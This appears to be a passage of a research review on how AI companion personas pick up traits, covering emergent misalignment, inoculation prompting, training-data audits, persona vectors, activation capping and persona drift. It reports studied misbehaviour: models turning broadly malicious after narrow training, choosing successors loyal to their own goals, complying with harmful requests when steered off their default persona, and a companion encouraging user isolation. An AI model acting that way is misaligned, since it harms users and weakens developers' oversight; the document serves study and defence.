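Tan and colleagues first tested two harmless traits. They trained a model on short maths problems with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters, and it picked up both habits. When they began each example with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model trained on the same answers, but afterwards, without the instruction, it replied in English and still often used capitals. They then tested emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, cheating and unpopular tastes. In all three cases, using the same training instruction, which told the model that it was a malicious assistant, greatly reduced the misalignment, though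 the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

The wording of the instruction matters, and adding just any text before the examples isn't enough. With insecure code, an instruction that described the hidden flaws worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention them did not.

Writing insecure code is evidence of malice unless the user asked for it, in which case it is evidence of obedience. In Marks and colleagues' analogy, a child praised for bullying learns to bully, but a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act.

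Tan and colleagues give a more mechanical account, compatible with this one. Training penalises each token by −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a token that was already probable changes the model little. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.9, the penalty drops from 4.6 to 0.1 (using natural logarithms), and the model learns little from that word.

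In a follow-up experiment, they came close to building an archetype from nothing by training a small model to write in capitals when told that it was Alice and in Spanish when told that it was Bob. An instruction that relied on those associations could work as an inoculation after this training, but not before it. The names had come to stand for the habits, and "mafia boss" could also stand for habits that nobody lists.

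A separate group tested the same method at about the same time, in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In one test, training favoured playful, brief replies. When the model was instructed to be brief during training, it became nearly as playful as it would have otherwise but learned almost none of the brevity.

The remedy has limits. Tan and colleagues found that some later instructions, including one that merely told the model that it wrote insecure code, could still bring out broadly malicious answers. The training had changed the model's default behaviour without removing the malicious cluster of traits. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation instructions often fail to produce the bad trait, perhaps because the model refuses to show it, and that the method tends to work less well when this happens. The best of ten rewordings asked the model to play a villainous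 adviser. This is only one result, selected from ten, but it is consistent with the idea that a fictional role brings out a cluster of traits more easily than a direct order does.

If the theory is right, companies that train models on roleplay should take the easy precaution of keeping the character description attached to each training example and dropping examples in which the character contradicts it. When a character described as jealous says something jealous, the description explains the line, so the model learns little about how it should behave elsewhere. If the character is described as a patient teacher, the description doesn't explain the line, and the model may infer that characters in general are jealous. No published experiment seems to have tested this on a persona product.

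### How complete the theory is

Marks and colleagues are confident that the theory captures an important part of how assistants behave, but unsure how much it leaves out. They ask whether post-training also gives the model goals separate from those of any character. They also think the theory might become less accurate as developers do more post-training, since the characters come from pretraining. Post-training grew a great deal during 2025, and they did not notice the theory becoming less accurate, but they did not measure this.

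In one experiment, Marks and colleagues found that the assistant's preferences affected text written in the user's voice, which a simple version of the theory would not predict. They wrote a user message saying that a coin toss would decide between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one that it tends to avoid, and stopped just before the result. The model completed the sentence with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, the pretrained version typically gave each result about half the probability. Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, perhaps including every other character. If so, a character's unspecified traits can come from the assistant as well as from the genre.

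Two of the proposed alternatives seem especially relevant to companion products. In the first, post-training teaches the model a simple mechanism for switching between characters. A company that trained its model to keep users talking might end up with one that switches from a dull character to a more gripping one, although no single character wants to keep anyone talking. If the model turned a gentle boyfriend possessive because possessive boyfriends hold people's attention, the change would look just like the effect of an archetype. Examining what the company rewarded might reveal the cause, which studying the genre would not.

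In the second, the model simulates a whole story, and the plot shapes what the characters do, whatever they intend. Marks and colleagues give the example of a helpful assistant in a story of gradual corruption, who has no plan to become corrupt. Romance plots also have required events, such as a quarrel. Luca might therefore sulk because of a romance trope rather than his archetype, even if his description makes him calm.

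Betley's and Tan's experiments also differ from persona products. They all changed the model itself, usually with many examples of the behaviour, while a creator who types a description changes only the text that the model continues. Both methods might work by changing which character the model is likely to play, but that still needs to be shown.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) found that models trained on stories took on the behaviour of the characters they most resembled, both in personas set by an instruction and in the default assistant. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) directly compares the effects of instructions and training. Its experiments used one or the other to bring out a single trait in a model, then measured changes in traits that weren't targeted. The side effects of instructions and of fine-tuning on examples were moderately similar, with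 a correlation of 0.58. The paper calls the persona selection model "directionally correct".

But the same paper found that the effects of training with no particular target trait predicted the side effects of fine-tuning just as well, also at 0.58. A large part of the change in untargeted traits therefore doesn't depend on the trait the researchers chose, so the model can't have inferred it from that trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, the model examined for this, part of the change was a drift back towards its state before post-training. This is a good reason to trust the result from the bird names, which point to a specific century, more than results in which a model becomes generally worse.

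The closest study to the occupation swap is *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025), which instructed models to adopt a persona, such as an occupation or a political position, and then checked characteristics that the instruction had not mentioned. The models were often consistent about the persona's happiness and personality. Gap-filling would produce this consistency, but so would giving every persona the same pleasant temperament, and the paper did find a bias towards socially desirable answers. The models also had more difficulty maintaining traits such as antagonism. A persona as mild as an economist may not be enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

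## What the training text contributes

A model can fill gaps in a character with a genre's usual traits only if it has learned the genre from text. Developers pretrain models on novels and fan fiction, and a company may then fine-tune its model on roleplay logs or interactive stories. Both kinds of training can also include text that earlier chatbots produced, which may have its own recurring traits. A persona company can choose its fine-tuning stories, but it can't control the pretraining if it runs its characters on another developer's model.

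### Novels and fan fiction

BookCorpus is the best-documented collection of fiction used to train language models, and one of the oldest. Researchers built it around 2014 from about 11,000 free e-books on Smashwords, a site for self-published authors. Google used it to train BERT, and OpenAI used it for early GPT models. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, examined a copy and found only 7,185 different books. Romance was the largest genre, with 26.1% of the files, ahead of fantasy with 13.6%. Vampires were a separate category, with 5.4%. In 2021, romance made up 16% of the books that Smashwords listed by default, so BookCorpus probably had a larger share of romance than the site did.

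One of the romances was tagged "alpha male" and "submissive female" and opened with a notice that it was for adults. Someone browsing the site would see the tags before choosing the book, but a model doesn't choose its training text. One version of BookCorpus combined all the books into two long files of sentences, with no division by genre. Bandy and Vincent warn that a model trained on many books like this one could produce similar text for people who never agreed to read it.

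BookCorpus held just under a billion words, while even small research models now train on hundreds of billions. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training data, so Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, inferred what it contained from the model's answers. They took 100 short passages from each of 571 works of fiction, removed a character's name from each passage, and asked the model to fill it in. The passages contained no other names, so a person who hasn't read the book has almost no chance of getting the answer right. One of the researchers tried and scored zero. GPT-4 got 23.5% right for science fiction and fantasy, 5.4% for horror and 2.9% for romance.

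The test measures how well a model has memorized particular books, which depends partly on how many copies of each are online, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 was trained on little romance. A model could be trained on ten thousand mafia romances once each, retain none of the names, and still predict accurately how the husband behaves. A model can learn an archetype without memorizing any one book, but it needs the same pattern in many of them.

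Chang and colleagues also found that when GPT-4 guessed a name wrongly, it was about four times as likely to offer one associated with the books it had memorized best as one associated with those it had memorized worst. Names from well-known fiction were therefore carrying over into unrelated stories. This evidence covers only names, but traits could carry over in the same way.

The evidence for fan fiction is more indirect. *Fifty Shades of Grey*, whose hero is rich, controlling and possessive, began as fan fiction. Chang and colleagues found it in BookCorpus, and GPT-4 filled in 49% of its missing names. *Experimental Narratives* (2023) suggests fan-fiction forums only as a possible source for GPT's stories. The large fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own hosts over 15 million works, according to *FicSim* (2025). In December 2022 it blocked Common Crawl, an organisation that copies much of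 the web, but the block does not remove any earlier copies. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) notes that Common Crawl supplied 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, the model before GPT-4.

Recent models have trained on whole novels. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that further training on fiction led three commercial models to reproduce long passages from novels by unrelated writers. 80 of the 81 books they tested are in two well-known pirated collections. One is *Twilight*, a vampire romance whose hero secretly watches the heroine sleep. Before the extra training, GPT-4o reproduced very little of the test books, so post-training seems to have hidden the text without removing it. Fine-tuning a persona model on new fiction may therefore also lead it to reproduce older fiction that the company never chose. Liu and colleagues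 tested only whether models recite novels, not whether they behave like the heroes.

A model can also use what it has read without reciting it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) describes a user who asked GPT-4 for a scene in which two characters from the video game *Persona 4* turn out to be evil. The user listed each character's traits but gave no location and no other characters. GPT-4 set the scene in a food court and brought in the rest of the heroes' team, all of which is correct for the game. This is a harmless kind of implied behaviour. The model could have learned about the food court from a fan wiki as easily as from fan fiction, and the user had explicitly requested the villainy. To play a controlling mafia husband, a model would also have to fill gaps from fiction it knows, but in this example it added only a place and a cast.

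### AI Dungeon

The clearest example of fine-tuning text affecting a product is AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched in December 2019. The player types an action and the model writes what happens next. The game's developer had fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on about 30 megabytes of interactive stories from a hobbyists' website, along with some *Dungeons & Dragons* material. GPT-2's pretraining text was about 40 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much.

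Players noticed that the same few characters, with odd and distinctive names, kept appearing in unrelated adventures. According to TV Tropes, a wiki about fiction, this became a running joke that Latitude acknowledged. In 2021 someone read the fine-tuning stories, some of which were sexually explicit, and found the characters there. The game also tended to put them in the same situations as the stories did. By that year Latitude had moved its better versions to GPT-3, a much larger model, and the characters still appeared.

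AI Dungeon also produced sexual content that players hadn't asked for. Utah Business' *Latitude Games AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* describes a reporter's first game, in which she played a princess rescuing her kingdom. She had turned off the safe mode, and the story soon became sexually graphic. Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, told her this was "not something we expected". Screen Rant reports that some players saw the game sexualise innocent scenes involving child characters without being prompted.

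The names are very good evidence of the fine-tuning stories' influence, because when an invented name that appears almost nowhere else turns up in the output, there is little doubt about where it came from. Sexual content is harder to trace. GPT-3's training data from the web included plenty of it, and players were asking for it too. It also faced fewer restrictions, since OpenAI required most of its customers to filter out sexual content but made an exception for Latitude, as Simonite (2021) reports in *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*, reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The fine-tuning stories probably contributed to the sexual themes, since the characters reappeared in their usual situations, but nobody has shown how much.

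Latitude's response shows how hard it is to repair such a problem afterwards. In early 2021 the company learned that players were publishing stories depicting the sexual exploitation of children, as it recounts in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*. That April it began testing a filter on players' stories without telling them. The filter flagged an "eight-year-old laptop", among other things, and the game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6. The filter blocked some of the model's output but did not change what the model had learned, and a month later the odd names from the fine-tuning stories were still appearing.

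The Character.AI users who thought characters had picked up bad habits from other people's chats were describing a similar process, with roleplay logs in place of hobbyists' stories. Their suspicion is plausible, because a model fine-tuned on thousands of conversations with jealous boyfriends would probably play more jealous boyfriends. But the users couldn't read the training data, so they couldn't do the check that settled the question for AI Dungeon. Such logs may also be sold. Oregon's attorney general has challenged a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats, and a buyer with permission to train on them would have one of the largest collections of roleplay.

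### Stories by earlier chatbots

WildChat is a public dataset of over a million conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a free website, after agreeing that researchers could publish them. Gupta and colleagues analysed the 573,453 in English. About 34% involved fiction, including roleplay. Roughly half of those were fan fiction and 27% were sexually explicit. These figures mostly reflect a small group of enthusiasts, because 2% of the fiction users had more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Counting one conversation per user reduces the share of fiction to 7.1%.

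The stories those enthusiasts requested have since become training material. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo 3 model. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) searched that data and found 33 million documents labelled as literature among the 3.9 billion used for pretraining. They also found 78,958 stories in the post-training data, about three quarters of them derived from WildChat. Many were fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and several of the main topics frequently included adult material.

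A model trained on fan fiction and erotica can still write a different kind of story by default. Hamilton and Mimno asked an OLMo model and three commercial ones for a story, with no further instructions, 5,000 times each. The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, a character called Elias in 26.5%, and at least one of 11 such words in 88.3%. Elias is about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in contemporary novels, and only 3.8% of the stories in OLMo 3's post-training data contain any of the 11 words.

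The share rose over the stages of post-training, from 3.0% among the stories the model learned to imitate, to 8.0% among those marked as the better of two answers, to 10.9% among those used for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and receives scores. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training favours the safest stories, which would explain why models rarely write the adult material. They also think that all current models have probably been trained on such preference data, which would explain why models from four developers often write about the same lighthouse keeper.

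This makes it much harder to predict a persona's behaviour by counting books in the training text. Even if romance made up a quarter of that text, the model's characters could still be gentle, because post-training might reward gentleness. Post-training could also make a possessive boyfriend as common as Elias in the model's stories, even if he were rare in the training text. However, the experiment requested stories without describing a character, and a request for a mafia boss would presumably produce something less like the lighthouse stories.

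### Adding good and bad characters to pretraining

Audits can show that a text was in a model's training data, but finding out what difference it made requires changing the data and training again. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with stories and articles about AI. They tested whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly too, as the paperclip example suggests.

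The researchers pretrained four versions of a fairly small model with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI and stories about evil machines, such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus millions of extra documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The extra documents for one version described AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and those for the other described AIs behaving well. Other chatbots wrote these documents, so the experiment also tests how much chatbot-written text can affect a later model.

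Tice and colleagues then told each version that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible actions. For example, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own goals. The extra documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the other 1,503 tested whether any effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover.

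| Pretraining text | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would make the bad choice half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% is not very alarming, and it disappeared in situations the documents did not cover. The fall to 9% is much more impressive, and it carried over to those situations.

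All four versions then went through the same post-training. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version that had read about well-behaved AIs. The version that had read extra stories of bad AIs now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. The lasting harm that many people fear from bad examples in pretraining did not appear in this experiment, although the benefit of good examples did last.

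### From AI characters to romance and horror

If 1% of the training text can change how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave, a similar amount might change its predictions for other characters, such as a mafia boss. Tice and colleagues began to test this. They wrote 28,872 stories about a virtuous entity, using an invented label in place of "AI", and then told a model trained on the stories that it was that entity. The model made fewer bad choices than the ordinary version. But its other training text had also gone through the filter, which reduces bad choices by itself, so the stories may account for only part of the improvement.

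In another variant, the researchers rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include a kindly AI, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a steadfast AI companion. These novels helped much less than the main experiment's documents, which described the AI directly. The researchers point out that much of a novel is plot and scenery, and that the AI was often a minor character. The documents also resembled the test questions much more closely than the novels did. Romance novels differ from the rewritten novels in an important way, because the possessive husband is usually a central character and behaves possessively through much of the story.

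The effects on personality were also narrow. The documents about well-behaved AIs lowered the model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but barely changed broad traits such as extraversion and agreeableness, so it is doubtful that a few examples of one behaviour would replace a whole archetype. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, each version was trained only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from a month of conversation as a boyfriend persona. The experiment is a good reason to try the same thing with romance and horror, but its results aren't enough to predict what would happen.

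### Filtering, better examples and separation

Filtering out the fiction that teaches the harmful traits is the simplest remedy, but these traits are a large part of fiction. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* mentions a study of training data that counted threats, insults, flirting and all sexual content as toxic language, and remarks that novels would be "rather dull" without them. A filter using that definition would remove *Fifty Shades of Grey* and most of Shakespeare. Young users already complain that villains on Character.AI suddenly develop morals, and a model that had never read a threat would presumably play villains less convincingly.

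Filtering can also leave a model with little knowledge of good behavior. Tice and colleagues' filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents and reduced bad choices. But the filtered model scored higher on manipulativeness and similar traits than the unfiltered one, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should behave and was closer to guessing. A model trained on no text about jealous husbands might likewise have learned little about what a decent man does when he feels jealous.

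Adding better examples looks more promising than filtering. Marks and colleagues recommend it for AI characters, and in the experiment it worked far better than filtering without changing the rest of the training text. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the bad option and rejects it, so the stories still include temptation. A romance equivalent might have a mafia boss who frightens his rivals, wants to have his wife followed, and decides against it. A company could also add such text late in training. When Tice and colleagues added the documents only in the last 1% of training before post-training, the post-trained model made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they included the documents throughout.

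However, the models with added documents scored two to four percentage points lower on average on general tests of ability. The harm to fiction could be larger, although nobody has measured it. If a small set of favoured stories can put lighthouses in half of a model's output, a small set of stories about well-behaved mafia bosses could make a model write every mafia boss as the same character. The added examples would need to be varied, which is difficult if a chatbot writes them.

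Text about children needs a stricter rule, because a model that has learned to write both sexual scenes and child characters may combine them, as some AI Dungeon players reported. A developer can keep the two apart by removing one of them from the training text. A company that sells romance to adults could leave children out of its fine-tuning stories and lose very little. The developer of a general model would have to remove sexual material instead, and with it a good deal of romance and literary fiction, because removing children would mean losing most family novels and nearly all children's books. Sorting the text would be easier where authors have labelled it, as fan-fiction writers often do, if the labels are kept when the text is copied.

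Separating the material only in the fine-tuning stories may not be enough, because the base model could still have been trained on both. Models are also good at combining things that never appeared together in training. Walton's favourite illustration of AI Dungeon was a player who gives a dragon a pastry and then opens a bakery with the dragon, a story that presumably has few parallels in the training text. Separating the material should make the forbidden combination less likely, but a company would still have to check what its characters write.

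### What would prove the link

To prove that a text caused a behaviour, researchers would need to train two copies of a model on data that differ only in that text, then compare their behaviour. Luca, the invented mafia boss who has one of his men follow the user home, could be a test case. One copy would train on mafia romances in which husbands have their wives watched. The other would train on the same romances with those scenes rewritten, keeping the amount of text and the type of character the same. Each copy would then play Luca in the same conversation several hundred times. If only the first copy had the user followed, and the difference survived a second round of training, the scenes would be the cause.

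Doing this for pretraining takes a lot of computing. Each of the small models in the experiment by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, and commercial models are much larger. Fine-tuning would take far less, since the text may be only 30 megabytes. An even easier test would be to copy AI Dungeon's accident on purpose. Researchers could give the husbands in the fine-tuning stories a harmless but very unusual habit, such as winding a particular clock before bed, and see whether Luca picks it up. If he did, that would show that habits pass from those stories to the character, but not that any particular harmful habit had come the same way.

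Tice and colleagues have met most of this standard for the choices of a small AI assistant. AI Dungeon comes closest among commercial products, but the good evidence about it concerns names, and nobody has published a comparison with a version that wasn't trained on the stories. No published experiment seems to have traced a harmful trait in a companion product to a particular text. A company that fine-tunes its own characters could run the Luca test, but outside researchers would first need the company's model and training data.

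## Persona traits inside the model and over long conversations

Researchers need the training data to find the text that taught a model a trait, but they can find the trait inside the model without that data. As a model processes each token, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called *activations*. Researchers can record these numbers while the model writes jealous replies and while it writes calm ones. If the two sets differ consistently, they can use the difference to measure jealousy. They could then check whether a crime boss persona and a dentist persona differ on this measure as well as in what they say.

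### Measuring a trait

Chen and colleagues set out the usual method in 2025 and called the result a *persona vector*. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied it to 240 traits. For each trait, another language model wrote five pairs of opposite instructions, such as to be harsh or to stay polite. The model under study answered questions under both kinds of instruction, and the researchers averaged its activations over each group of answers. The persona vector is the difference:

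v = average with the trait − average without the trait

Models don't always follow instructions, so a judge model also scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which measured altruism, kept a pair of answers only if the one meant to be altruistic scored at least 50 and the other scored less.

Here is an invented example in which each reply has only two activations instead of thousands.

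| | First reply | Second reply | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous | (3, 5) | (5, 5) | (4, 5) |
| Calm | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |

The persona vector for jealousy is (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A reply's score is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The average jealous reply scores 6.4 and the average calm one 1.4. A new reply at (2, 3) scores 3.6, slightly closer to the calm average.

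So far, this shows only that the direction is correlated with jealousy. To test whether it affects behaviour, researchers change the activations while the model is writing, which they call *steering*. Adding half the persona vector to (2, 3) gives (3.5, 5), which scores 6.1, almost as high as a typical jealous reply. Removing the direction from (2, 3) leaves (−0.16, 0.12), which scores 0. If the model's replies turn jealous after the addition and calm after the removal, the direction helps to produce jealousy.

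But the subtraction picks up everything that differs between the two groups. If the jealous replies also contain more swearing, the vector will partly represent swearing. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) suggests that persona vectors overlap with whatever makes a model refuse harmful requests. Steering against unwanted traits cut them to below 6% in models that had shown them 4% to 34% of the time, usually with little loss of coherence. In one case, however, steering a Llama model against making things up reduced its coherence to 40%.

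Chen and colleagues also proposed *preventative steering*, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that training puts less pressure on the model to learn it. This resembles inoculation prompting but uses a vector instead of an instruction. In the same audit, fine-tuning on examples of a trait raised it to between 89% and 100%, and preventative steering only partly suppressed it. The steering also mostly made the models safer in other respects, except in the case of sycophancy in Llama. Each result comes from a single run.

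### The toxic persona feature

A persona vector can only measure a trait that somebody thought to look for. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) started from the bad behaviour and searched for its cause. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks activations down into a few active features out of a possible 2.1 million. Each feature has its own direction, which researchers can use to steer the model.

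The team compared OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, which causes emergent misalignment. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on a set of test questions, steered the model with each, and narrowed these to the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour.

The researchers called the strongest feature the "toxic persona". In ordinary web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. When they added it to the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

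This is good evidence that a model uses some of the same internal features to represent a villain's lines and to misbehave as an assistant. Several of the other nine features also involve fiction, including one for conflict in fan fiction and one for sarcastic fictional characters. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in the feature for sarcastic characters, and gave more absurd answers, than models trained on subtly wrong advice. That makes sense if the model is inferring what kind of person would give such advice, since someone who tells you never to see a doctor may well be joking.

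The researchers didn't test the toxic persona feature on possessive boyfriend characters, though their short label for it includes "dysfunctional relationships", which might suggest a connection. The feature also isn't a general measure of badness. Steering with it increased recommendations to break the law but not factual errors, while steering with a feature for satire did increase factual errors.

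The feature might still be useful to a company that fine-tunes a model on roleplay. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the usual test for misalignment still gave a score of zero. But its activity would presumably also rise whenever the model played a villain well. The company would need to check for it when the model plays characters such as patient teachers and gentle boyfriends, for whom the feature should be inactive.

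### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues also made vectors for whole characters. They told three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and recorded 1,200 replies for each role. They then looked for the directions along which the role vectors differed most.

The main axis was nearly the same in all three models. Fantastical characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan fall at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants fall at the other. The default assistant is almost at the consultants' extreme. Among traits, "romantic" was one of the five least like Gemma's assistant. A vampire lover persona would therefore probably start far from the character that post-training was meant to make safe, though distance alone doesn't make it harmful.

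The researchers defined the *Assistant Axis* as the average activations of the default assistant minus the average for the roles. Steering the models away from the assistant made them more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the company that developed it, but after steering it said it was born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, the models often wrote in a mystical, theatrical style, even when the assigned role was an ordinary one such as a debugger.

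This axis seems to exist in some form before post-training. The main directions were almost identical in the pretrained and post-trained versions of Gemma, and steering two pretrained models towards the assistant made them describe themselves as therapists and consultants more often. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also tracked directions for traits, including "evil", from pretraining into post-training. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that features active in roleplay and in storytelling move a model along a similar axis, so the model may process playing a character partly as writing a story.

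Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the assistant matters for safety by giving a model a role and an unrelated question, followed by a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the model complied, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance therefore leaves at least 73% of the variation unexplained. Some of that variation depends on the role itself, since the angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

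The team then tried limiting movement along the axis, which they call *activation capping*. It sets a floor, τ, for the score on the axis and corrects any activations, h, that fall below it:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the score, calculated as in the jealousy example. If the Assistant Axis were (0.6, 0.8) and the floor were 5, activations of (2, 3) would score 3.6, and capping would move them to (2.84, 4.12), which scores 5. Activations that scored 6 would not change.

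Lu and colleagues constrained activations in several layers of Qwen and Llama so that their scores could not fall below a floor near the assistant's usual score. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned the model a harmful persona. Overall performance did not fall on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

This is an impressive result for such a simple change, but the benefit might be smaller on a fresh set of prompts, because the researchers tried many settings and reported the one that did best on these same tests. Without capping, the prompts succeeded at least 65% of the time, so a 60% reduction still leaves a quarter or more of the replies harmful. Capping also requires access to the model's activations, which a company usually lacks if it rents the model from another developer.

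None of the four tests measured how well the model plays a character, which is the most important gap for a persona product. In one example, the capped Qwen still took on the role of a criminal information broker while declining to help with crimes, which is how a company would want a crime boss character to behave. But capping works by keeping every character close to the consultants, so a vampire could easily end up talking like a consultant.

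### From "evil" to the vampire lover

A direction for "evil" differs from a direction for "vampire lover". The vampire lover is devoted, secretive, charming and dangerous, often to the person he loves. A model playing him could score low on "evil" and still control the user's life.

Adding up the vectors for the character's separate traits may not reproduce the character either. When *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) combined traits in pairs, sometimes both stayed strong, sometimes one suppressed the other, and sometimes both weakened. The overlap between traits also seems fairly small. When *PERSONA* (2026) steered a model to be more nervous, its carelessness also increased, but only 18% as much as its nervousness. In *Persona Non Grata* (2026), the average similarity between the directions for broad personality traits was about 0.09 in one Llama model, on a scale where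 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

An archetype could still bring in several traits together, because unrelated directions can become active at the same time. In the two-number example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are unrelated, but moving towards (1, 1) increases both numbers. Similarly, the words "mafia boss" could increase jealousy, secrecy and control even if the model represents each one separately.

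Researchers could check this by replacing a mafia boss with a dentist in a description that never mentions jealousy, then scoring both sets of replies on the jealousy direction. If the mafia boss scored higher, the archetype would have introduced jealousy inside the model. Lu and colleagues computed vectors for roles and traits in the same models, so this comparison should take little work. Researchers would still need to check the scores against what the characters say.

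However, results from steering may not carry over to descriptions. *Persona Non Grata* found that the same persona can be safe or dangerous depending on how researchers put it into the model. Surprisingly, in the Llama model, steering towards conscientiousness pushed the activations away from refusal, while steering towards neuroticism pushed them closer to it.

### Persona drift

*Persona drift* is a change in a persona's behaviour over a conversation without any change to its description. Researchers use the term for two opposite movements. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses it for a model's drift away from an assigned role, usually back towards its default behaviour. This would include a model that is playing a vampire and starts answering in bullet points. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses it for drift away from the default personality that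 the developer gave the model, which would include an assistant that starts declaring its love.

The first kind of drift can happen quickly. Both papers cite Li and colleagues, who found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. A likely reason is that the description has less influence as the conversation gets longer.

Lu and colleagues studied drift during conversations by having other models play users for up to 15 turns. The three models they tested stayed close to the assistant persona when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of whether AI is conscious. The user's latest message predicted fairly well how close the next reply would be to the assistant persona, accounting for 53% to 77% of the variation, but it poorly predicted the change from the previous reply. Drift may therefore depend more on what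 the user has led the conversation to than on its length. Drift can also reverse. When Qwen was playing the criminal information broker and the user asked several practical questions, it moved back towards the assistant persona and then refused the next harmful request about half the time.

One of their test conversations closely resembles one on a companion product, although Qwen had no character description. A simulated user confided in the model and gradually gave up on other people. Qwen promised to be there "forever" and didn't encourage the user to talk to anyone else. With capping, it still offered support but suggested contact with other people. This is only one conversation, and it was designed to go wrong, but it shows that a model can become an unhealthy companion even when no one has given it a romantic character to play.

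### Characters who become safer

The most detailed study of assigned characters over long conversations found that the characters became safer. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models eight fictional personas, including HAL 9000, the boastful hunter Gaston and the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt. Each persona had conversations of over 100 rounds. In some, the user interviewed the character about its life, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe.

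The researchers cut each long conversation at ten points, from start to end, and attached the same test questions at each point, because generating a new conversation for every question would have cost too much. Some questions were harmful and others only sounded harmful, such as how to kill a Python script (a computer program).

At the start of conversations, models playing a persona answered more harmful questions than the same models without one, and also refused more harmless ones. As the conversations went on, they refused more harmful questions and became more like the models without a persona. Their style, knowledge and personality also became less like the character's, especially when the user wanted ordinary help, and the word patterns that distinguished them from the default model fell by 41%. Larger models kept more of their character, but not all of it.

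The safety gain is therefore mostly a side effect of the persona fading. A company that offers a vampire character would regard this fading as a fault, and might fix it by repeating the character description every few messages. That could also bring back the less safe behaviour seen early in the conversation.

The study may also exaggerate how unsafe the personas were at first, because it counted only explicit refusals. One model playing Michael Scott, the clueless manager from *The Office*, answered a question about shooting a politician by talking about exposing the politician's failings. That reply is harmless but counts as a failure to refuse. As the character fades, the model goes back to saying "I cannot", and its score improves even where its replies were never dangerous. This can't explain all of the improvement, because some early replies were worse, such as Lestat's encouragement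 of violence.

### Companions who become less safe

Other studies found the opposite trend. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of unsafe companion conversations rose from 9.8% with one reply to 28.1% with seven. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated young users and found that short tests underestimated the risk, and that estimates stabilized only after 140 turns. Both trends could be real, because the studies measured different things.

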